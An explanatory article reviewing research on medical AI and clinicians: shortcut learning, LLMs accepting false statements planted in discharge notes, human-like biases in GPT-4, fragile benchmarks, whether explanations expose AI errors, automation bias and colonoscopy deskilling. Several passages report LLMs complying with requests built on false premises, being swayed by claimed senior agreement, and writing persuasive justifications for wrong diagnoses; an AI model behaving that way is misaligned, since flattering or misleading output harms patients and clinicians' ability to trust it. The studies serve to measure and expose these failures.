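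Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several models appeared to detect the disease on chest X-rays. Researchers at the University of Washington found that the models relied on text markers in the images and on how patients were positioned (Allen School, 2021). These details differed between the sources of the X-rays, so they helped predict who had COVID-19 in the developers' data but would be useless or misleading in another hospital.

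A shortcut can also be a real medical feature. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* describes research on more than 8,000 samples from four types of cancer. Some models seemed to detect mutations in the BRAF gene from microscope images, but may have detected another genetic feature that often accompanies them. Such a model will tend to be wrong for a patient who has only one of the two. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested models within narrower groups, such as tumours that all had the second feature. For some tasks, AI was right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for a prediction from the tumour grade, which pathologists already assess.

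Testing in the developer's own hospital may not reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there. A clinician who sees the model do well may assume that it responds to the same signs of disease that she does.

### Changes over time

A model that was accurate when a hospital tested it may become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners, doctors adopt new treatments and new diseases appear. This need not happen quickly. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in the sepsis model's performance over their five-and-a-half-month study.

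A model can also change the data that researchers later use to judge it. One common definition of sepsis requires organ damage, as well as a doctor's orders for antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. If an alert prompts a doctor to order the antibiotics and culture, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition, and the alert looks correct. An alert may also lead to treatment that prevents organ damage, in which case the patient never meets the definition and a useful alert counts as a false alarm.

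Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the first of these effects may have inflated their results. They think the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by not showing the scores to clinicians.

### Missing and false inputs

The new sepsis model is unreliable during a patient's first hour in hospital if the results of a complete blood count, a routine test, have not arrived. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period without a blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The model's AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan therefore does not apply to them, and the absence of an alert is no reassurance that they don't have sepsis.

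With LLMs, a bigger worry is text that is present but wrong. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether 20 LLMs would accept false medical statements. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, doctors took real hospital discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. The researchers also used 140 health myths from social media and some invented cases. They ran more than 3.4 million prompts, including neutral ones that asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated information.

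With the neutral prompts, the models accepted nearly a third of the false statements. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the rate was 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the social media posts. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical advice. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while some small models accepted more than 60%. Larger models generally did better, and much stronger ones have since come out, so these rates may be too high for current systems.

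In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, one of the researchers concludes that what matters for the models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written." The difference between notes and posts doesn't establish this, because the two contained different claims, and a notorious myth may be easier to recognise than a plausible error in a discharge note. The models also accepted few of the false statements in the invented cases. Better evidence comes from prompts that presented the same claims in different ways, where models on average accepted more claims when the prompt added that a senior clinician agreed.

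Mistakes in medical records could spread through LLM summaries. If a summary repeats a false statement from a note, a doctor who reads both may think the summary confirms the note, even though the note was the summary's only source for the statement.

A doctor's question can contain a false assumption too. *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, from Mass General Brigham, describes an experiment in which researchers asked LLMs to warn people about side effects of Tylenol and recommend acetaminophen instead. These are two names for the same drug, and the models could match them correctly when asked. GPT models still complied with all 50 requests of this kind, and the most resistant model complied with 42%.

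### LLMs with human-like biases

An LLM can also give different advice when correct facts are presented differently. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (*NEJM AI*, 2024), Wang and Redelmeier tested GPT-4 for ten biases known from research on doctors. They wrote two versions of a short case for each bias, with the same clinical facts but different wording or emphasis. GPT-4 answered each version 500 times, each time in the role of a different clinician.

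*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases tested. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave the survival rate, but in only 12% when it gave the equivalent death rate. Earlier studies of doctors had found a gap of 34 percentage points, about half as large. The order of the facts also mattered. GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when the case began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it began with a history of chronic lung disease.

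All the answers came from one model, so the 500 roles are not equivalent to 500 doctors. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did not show the survival-rate effect and had some biases in the opposite direction from people's. Both models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that a model's advice can depend on how someone describes the patient. A doctor who already suspects a diagnosis may put the supporting evidence first, and the model's answer may then match her suspicion partly because of that order.

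Warning a model about cognitive biases may not make it much less biased. *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2025) tested prompts that included such a warning. The answers became 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%. A doctor could easily mistake these longer, more self-critical answers for better ones.

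### Why a high benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Many LLMs now do very well on medical benchmarks, but high scores can be fragile. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) repeatedly altered exam questions that models had answered correctly, and caused mistakes on 94% of them. Because the alterations were meant to provoke mistakes, doctors would see errors far less often in normal use.

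A model that answered every altered question correctly could still be wrong for a particular patient. Exam questions usually supply the relevant facts and have one correct answer, whereas a doctor may have an incomplete history or a test result that belongs to someone else. The questions also don't reflect how common each disease is in the doctor's clinic.

A single score also weights each type of patient by its share of the test. If 2% of the questions concern pregnant women, a model could get all of them wrong and still score 98%. A doctor who works in a maternity ward needs the result for those questions, and preferably a test on her own hospital's patients.

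### How clinicians overlook these limits

Most of the experiments in earlier sections used planted wrong outputs and did not test whether clinicians notice that a patient is unlike those in a model's data. Several well-known mental shortcuts could lead clinicians to overlook such a difference.

Base-rate neglect means judging how likely something is without taking enough account of how common it is. It would lead a clinician to read "90% accurate" as a 90% chance of illness. Petrova notes that doctors struggled with such problems in earlier studies, while GPT-4 solved them almost perfectly. An LLM could help with the arithmetic, but someone would still have to supply the right prevalence for the local patients.

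People also tend to generalise too readily from a few successes. Suppose a doctor has checked a tool's output for 20 patients and found it right every time. A tool that is wrong 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of being right all 20 times, so the doctor cannot rule out a fairly high error rate. And if all 20 patients had common conditions, the doctor has learned little about whether the tool will be right for a patient with a rare one.

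The halo effect is the tendency to let one good quality influence judgements of unrelated ones. A radiologist might trust a tool's output on one finding because the tool does well on another. At Stanford, the second model that Chapagai and colleagues tested detected 70% of cases of collapsed lung tissue, a higher share than on the NIH images, but no cases of oedema.

Finally, people often judge from the information in front of them without asking what is missing, a habit Kahneman called "what you see is all there is." A model's label may state its intended use (the patients, setting and task its maker says it is suited for), but a busy clinician may not think to compare this with the patient. A doctor who sees a low sepsis score may never ask whether the blood count had arrived when the model calculated the score.

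## Do expertise and explanations help clinicians catch AI errors?

Experienced clinicians handle wrong AI advice somewhat better than beginners, but it still misleads many of them. When AI tools explain their answers, people often follow correct advice more readily. Explanations have rarely helped people reject wrong advice, and in one large experiment they made wrong advice more persuasive to lay people.

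### Experience

In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists coped best with wrong categories, but the experiment had no unaided readings for comparison. A Swedish experiment on ear infections did collect unaided answers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Participants had 30 seconds per photograph to choose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection, and fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. The choice matters because doctors often prescribe antibiotics for acute infections.

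Immediately afterwards, the participants saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made up the probabilities so that the AI favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three, an accuracy of 86%. The participants' overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

| Clinical experience | Accuracy when the AI was right (alone → with AI) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (alone → with AI) |
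| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

Hedman and colleagues write that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 20 percentage points. The claim seems to rest on counting doctors as misled only if they abandoned more right answers than they kept. When the AI was wrong, these doctors abandoned 0.9 right answers for every one they kept, which means they gave up about 47% of their right answers.

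Experience did help, though. The students gave up about 58% of their right answers (a ratio of 1.4). When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they corrected about 48% of their mistakes, compared with about 60% for the most experienced doctors. Doctors with up to five years' experience fell between the two groups on both measures, but closer to the students.

Only three photographs came with wrong advice, and they were unusually hard. Participants working alone got 41% of them right, compared with 67% of the others. Some of the changes were probably ordinary second thoughts, since participants changed 9% of their right answers even when the AI agreed with them.

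Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found a larger gap between trainees and fully trained clinicians, but they based this on very few decisions. Their software, ADIS, underlines sentences in a child's records that match the official criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis based on how many criteria it matched. Each of 21 clinicians judged four real cases, two of them with ADIS. They were right in 62.5% of decisions when ADIS's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

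ADIS was wrong in only ten of these decisions. Trainees made four of them and got none right, while clinicians who had completed their training got four out of six right. If trainees had an even chance of being right on such cases without any software, they would still get all four wrong one time in 16.

In one of the two cases that ADIS got wrong, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. ADIS suggested that the child did not, and two of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion gave the right answer, compared with three of the six who judged the case without ADIS. Clinicians can therefore overlook or discount even a plain statement in the record when they aren't using AI.

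Experience is a poor guide to who gains from AI overall. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict which of 140 radiologists did better on chest X-rays with AI. A later review, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many of the groups it compared had only one reader.

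These results can be consistent, because resisting wrong advice is only one part of the overall gain. In the ear experiment, all four groups gained between 10 and 12 percentage points overall, although the most experienced doctors were better at telling right advice from wrong. Years in practice are also a rough measure of skill. Hedman and colleagues point out that a doctor with long clinical experience may not have examined many infected ears.

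### What an explanation could reveal

An explanation is whatever the software shows to justify its output. The common kinds give a clinician different things to check.

| Explanation | What the clinician sees | What she could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map | Colours over the parts of an image that most influenced the output | Whether the coloured area contains a sign of the disease |
| Similar cases | Past images with the diagnosis that the AI suggests | Whether they really resemble her patient's image |
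| Feature list | Named signs, such as an irregular border, sometimes outlined on the image | Whether each sign is present |
| Written reasons | Sentences, usually from an LLM, that argue for the diagnosis | Whether each statement is true and supports the diagnosis |

An explanation might expose an error. If a model reports a collapsed lung but its heat map is brightest over a chest drain, the radiologist can guess that the model has learned to spot drains instead. But an explanation might also make a wrong answer more persuasive, because an answer usually sounds better with reasons.

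How well explanations help clinicians catch AI errors depends on whether explanations for right and wrong answers look different to them. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a doctor finds its explanation convincing for 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. An answer with a convincing explanation is then 96% likely to be right, and one with an unconvincing explanation only 56%, so the doctor knows which answers to examine more closely. If she is convinced just as often when the AI is wrong, an answer is 90% likely to be right whether or not its explanation convinces her, and any extra confidence she gets from a convincing explanation is misplaced.

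Heat maps often show where a model found its evidence but not how it interpreted that evidence. A map that is brightest over a mole, for example, fits a diagnosis of melanoma and a diagnosis of a harmless mole equally well. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, also reports that some maps change substantially after tiny changes to the image, while others colour a broad region instead of a precise structure.

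### Biased models with image explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations could keep clinicians from being misled by a model that uses the wrong evidence. According to HealthDay News (2023), the clinicians read nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure (when the lungs suddenly stop working properly). They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was to be the cause.

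Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians working in 13 US states two cases without AI, to measure their baseline accuracy. Six other cases included AI predictions, some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see these predictions with or without image explanations.

Standard models with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased models reduced it substantially, and explanations did not reverse the loss, even though they showed what was wrong with the models' reasoning. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which is a sign of age and not a reason to diagnose pneumonia.

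To benefit from such an explanation, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, understand why that matters, and give the prediction less weight. A clinician who expects a problem in the chest may see colour over the chest and look no further.

Later research gives little reason to think heat maps have become much more useful. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and similar methods were more clearly linked to clinicians' opinions of a tool than to their decisions. Similar cases and named medical features looked more promising for both, though the reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile".

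### Written reasons for lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, compared written reasons with other explanations. In the first of two experiments, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, assessing every photograph both with and without AI. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. The participants' accuracy was 69.7% without AI and 75.8% with it.

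Each participant saw the AI's predictions in one of four forms. The table shows how much each form changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| What the AI displayed | When it was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With an LLM's written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

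When the LLM gave reasons and not just a prediction, the benefit of right advice was about 56% larger and the harm of wrong advice about 45% larger. People apparently followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong, without becoming much better at telling which it was. The similar break-even error rates support this: lay people would have stopped benefiting from the AI if it had been wrong 39% of the time with written reasons, and 37% of the time with only the prediction.

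The extra benefit and the extra harm could each be due to chance. The gap between the two was wider with written reasons than with the prediction alone, but this difference was only just significant (P = .035).

The researchers used one model to make the diagnosis and told GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, to justify it whether it was right or wrong. When the first model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. An LLM that was allowed to contradict the diagnosis might have warned people about some of the mistakes.

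In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. Their first choice was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever form of explanation they saw.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, quotes Xu's interpretation that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while for someone with less experience "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". This fits the finding that medical students relied more on the AI than physicians did on the same task.

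But the physicians' steady accuracy is weak evidence that they caught the AI's errors. They started with an average accuracy of only 11.5%, so even if they had abandoned every right answer, their accuracy could not have fallen as much as the lay people's did. And a physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have followed bad advice without changing her score.

The comparison with students has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues classed people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Someone who doesn't recognise the diseases can meet that definition even if they ignore the AI. This may partly explain why deferential participants also did worse without the AI.

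Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only a prediction. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the LLM's reasons, but this difference could easily be due to chance. One apparent advantage of the reasons was that physicians who saw them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong, which could help them decide when to refer a patient to a specialist. However, physicians seemed to defer more to the AI when they saw its output before making their own judgement, particularly when it included written reasons.

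### Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found better results for written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

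Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis. Some of this advantage probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. But in an analysis of all the cases, radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better after adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy.

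Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. That seems true compared with the list of five diagnoses. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the first diagnosis on the list 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. But the rate was almost the same, 30.6%, for a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation, so adding the reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice.

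Radiologists did follow correct advice more often when they saw the reasoning. The difference was largest when GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis but gave a faulty explanation. In those cases, radiologists followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with a single diagnosis. They may have recognised the right diagnosis and ignored the faulty reasons, or they may not have checked the reasons closely.

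### Explanations that a clinician can check

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that developers should stop asking LLMs to give users reasons for their answers. An LLM's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrived at its answer, but it looks like human thought, which may encourage people to defer to it. They base this argument on theory and earlier studies, and do not claim that written reasoning always increases deference.

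This objection is strong if a doctor uses the model's reasons to judge whether the model works properly, but it matters less if she uses them to examine the patient. If an LLM writes that a scan shows a fracture in the fourth rib, a radiologist can look at the rib, and what she sees is evidence about the patient regardless of how the LLM produced the sentence.

Some explanations make this kind of check easier. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two recognised signs of it in an image. The system names the signs and outlines where it found them, so the dermatologist can examine each one, knowing that the diagnosis depends on them.

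In tests, dermatologists trusted this system more than one without explanations and were more confident in their diagnoses. This would be a drawback if it happened equally when the advice was wrong. But *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, also found a small improvement in accuracy, of 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations. More experienced dermatologists did not clearly gain more or less than others, perhaps because all the participants knew the signs well enough to check.

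An explanation can contain only true statements and still lead someone to the wrong diagnosis if they don't know how often the sign it describes appears in harmless cases. The lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment could see that a mole was asymmetrical, and a short tutorial had taught them that asymmetry is a warning sign. They would have needed more experience to know how often harmless moles are asymmetrical too.

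Clinicians also have to make the effort to check, and researchers have rarely studied whether they do. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review of 20 studies, found none that tested whether clinicians understood an AI's explanations or changed their decisions because of them.

Even careful checking is better at catching commission errors than omission errors. A radiologist can look at a tumour that an AI has outlined and disagree, but if the AI reports a normal scan, there may be no outlined area to check. ADIS has the same limitation when it suggests that a child does not have autism. A doctor could confirm that it interpreted every underlined sentence correctly, but to find any behaviour it missed, she would have to read the rest of the record.

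## Do clinicians learn from experience when a tool is wrong?

Clinicians often do not learn from experience when a tool is wrong. In two experiments, physicians saw every patient's outcome immediately and still believed a wrong AI classification at the end. In hospitals, clinicians do change how they respond to an AI over time, but it is seldom clear from the records whether they have learned when it errs or have just become more deferential. A tool may also affect how clinicians work when it is switched off.

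### A wrong label that seemed right

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat an invented disease with an unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

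The labels "highly sensitive" and "lowly sensitive" did not predict how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered if they received the drug and 20% if they did not, so it raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the "lowly sensitive" ones. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the "lowly sensitive" ones.

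The physicians' own choices made the labels look right. The table shows the results that an average physician could expect to see.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 30 | 30 |
| Patients who receive the drug | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Recoveries with the drug | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Recoveries without the drug | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 (65%) | 14.4 (48%) |

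More of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered, but only because more of them received the drug. A physician who remembers only how many patients with each label recovered will conclude that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she has to compare the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at about the same rate (70%).

Even this comparison gives each physician only modest evidence. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would typically produce a difference of around 14 points in either direction. Some physicians therefore probably saw the drug do better in the "highly sensitive" group, but others would have seen the opposite, so chance cannot explain why the ratings favoured that group by 18.5 points on average.

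The wrong label would have harmed real patients. The average physician left 13 of the 30 patients labelled "lowly sensitive" untreated, and six or seven more of them would have recovered with the drug.

Physicians who gave the drug to more of these patients also rated it as more effective for them (a correlation of 0.40). They may have discovered by testing the label that it was wrong, or they may have doubted it from the start and so treated more patients. Neither physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they considered this AI significantly predicted how they used the drug.

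### A drug that did nothing

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect. Patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct answer for both was zero.

This result complicates the explanation for the first experiment. About 70% of patients recovered whatever their label, so the overall recovery rates did not support the labels. Yet the physicians' ratings still differed by about 20 points. The physicians may have counted only the recoveries that followed treatment, and the average physician could expect to see about 16 of these in the "highly sensitive" group and eight in the other. They may also have just kept believing the AI's labels.

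The evidence that the drug was useless was easier to see. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated, and about 18 of them recovered anyway. Psychologists call the mistaken belief that one thing causes another an illusion of causality. It is more common when the hoped-for result often happens by itself. A doctor could misjudge an AI in the same way. If most patients with a minor illness get better whatever she does, following the AI's advice will usually seem to have worked.

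Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the labels may have been partly reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or how well the AI had been tested, and doctors are generally right not to abandon an established classification after a few dozen patients. This defence is less convincing for the useless drug, because the instructions had described it as unproven.

The researchers recruited the participants online and took their word that they were doctors. The experiments also had no group that received the labels from a human. In an earlier study, the researchers found the same pattern among lay people without presenting the classification as an AI's, so the problem probably isn't specific to AI.

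### Radiologists who rejected fewer flags

Goldsmith-Pinkham analysed hospital records of 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, read by 389 radiologists. Eight sites introduced the AI between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed only 2% to 3% of the time throughout.

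The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. They may also have worried about liability, because missing a clot that the AI had flagged could be hard to defend. We cannot use the rejection rate to distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 85 of every 100 flags are right and 15 are wrong.

| | Flags rejected | Right flags rejected (missed clots) | Wrong flags accepted (false diagnoses) |
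| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 30 | 18 | 3 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| Second year, if they grew more deferential | 12 | 7 | 10 |

In this invented example, learning cuts the errors from 21 to 5. Deference cuts them to 17, because most flags are right, but it more than triples the number of patients given blood thinners for a clot they don't have. These drugs can cause serious bleeding.

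To tell learning from deference, researchers would need to know which flags were right. Experts could reread a random sample of flagged scans from both years without seeing the AI output or the original report. If radiologists had learned, they would have accepted more of the right flags while still rejecting most of the wrong ones. If they had become deferential, they would have accepted more of both.

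The existing records contain only indirect clues. The AI flagged about 11% of scans so, if nothing else had changed, accepting another 18 of every 100 flags should have raised the share of scans with a diagnosed clot by about two percentage points. The share did not visibly rise, averaging 10.1% before the AI and 10.3% with it. But emergency departments ordered 56% of the scans before the AI and 75% afterwards, and this change in patients could have hidden an increase.

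Second scans don't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right the first time, because a clot can form or dissolve between scans. Only 1,375 of 35,896 patients (3.8%) had a second scan within 30 days, and the published percentages imply that only about 26 of these had an AI flag that the radiologist had rejected on the first scan. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in about two-thirds of those cases, and that there was one in just under a third.

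Individual radiologists also changed in different ways. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. Among the most sceptical, at the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year but rose back to about 50% by the fifth. If everyone had been learning the same facts about the same tool, their rates should have moved closer together. But some of the spread is probably chance, because the median radiologist read only about five of these scans a month, which would produce around seven positive flags a year.

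### Bias that outlasts the tool

Clinicians may also come to agree with an AI because they have absorbed its criteria. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

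Learning from a model could improve clinicians' judgement if its criteria are good, but they could also pick up its mistakes. In an experiment that Vicente and Matute published in 2023, people carried out a simulated medical diagnosis with help from a biased AI. Although they could do the task well by themselves and the AI's errors were easy to see, they followed many of its wrong suggestions and later made the same kind of mistake without it.

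Their 2026 experiments used a similar design. Participants classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were more common. In the groups with AI, they judged 60 pictures with its suggestions and then 25 without. For some participants the AI's mistakes were all false alarms, and for others they were all missed cases. A participant who had learned to see disease in healthy tissue could therefore keep raising false alarms after the AI had gone. (Warnings about possible errors made people less likely to acquire the bias.)

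The participants were not clinicians, and they had only just learned the task. A pathologist with 20 years of practice may be much harder to influence. Kwong and colleagues' case study suggests that clinicians can be influenced too, but a single case study cannot show how often this happens or how long the effect lasts.

If clinicians inherit a model's bias, switching the model off will not undo all the harm. The model also becomes harder to check, because clinicians who have worked with it for years may share its mistakes. This could explain some of the growing agreement in the pulmonary embolism records. The experts who reread the scans should therefore be people who have never used that AI.

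### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors might also become worse at a task because an AI usually helps them with it, a process called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others, depending on the date. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

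| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months before the AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A trial that started after the doctors began using the AI would compare only the last two rows and show that the AI raised detection by 2.9 points, even though the doctors had found more adenomas before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this fall in unaided detection may account for some of the benefit of AI in randomised trials.

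In this study, detection of the most dangerous growths did not appear to fall. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per unaided colonoscopy after the AI was introduced as before, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

The study was observational, and the AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods it compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier and more tired doctors may have found fewer adenomas. But their total workload may not have risen nearly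 as much, because the extra patients filled time previously spent on screening.

The patients differed too. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before the AI was introduced, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had needed a colonoscopy. Detection fell at all four centres, most of all at the one with the highest initial rate, 39.7%. That is partly what one would expect if three unusually good months were followed by ordinary ones.

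Osmani also doubts that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by getting used to waiting for the AI to mark growths and so searching less actively when it was off. The study did not record how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether their habits had changed.

In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and say it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is absent or wrong.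 This is plausible, but the Polish study provides no evidence that the doctors got better at anything else. In the same correspondence, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

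| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their combined detection rate remained somewhat higher after they stopped using it, but mainly because three doctors with below-average rates performed few of the later colonoscopies. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, but the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial cannot rule out a loss only slightly smaller than the one in Poland.

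Pedersen and his colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore come from a temporary habit that fades once the AI is gone. Another possible reason is that the AI never helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may not have come to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which doctors might miss first if they searched less carefully.

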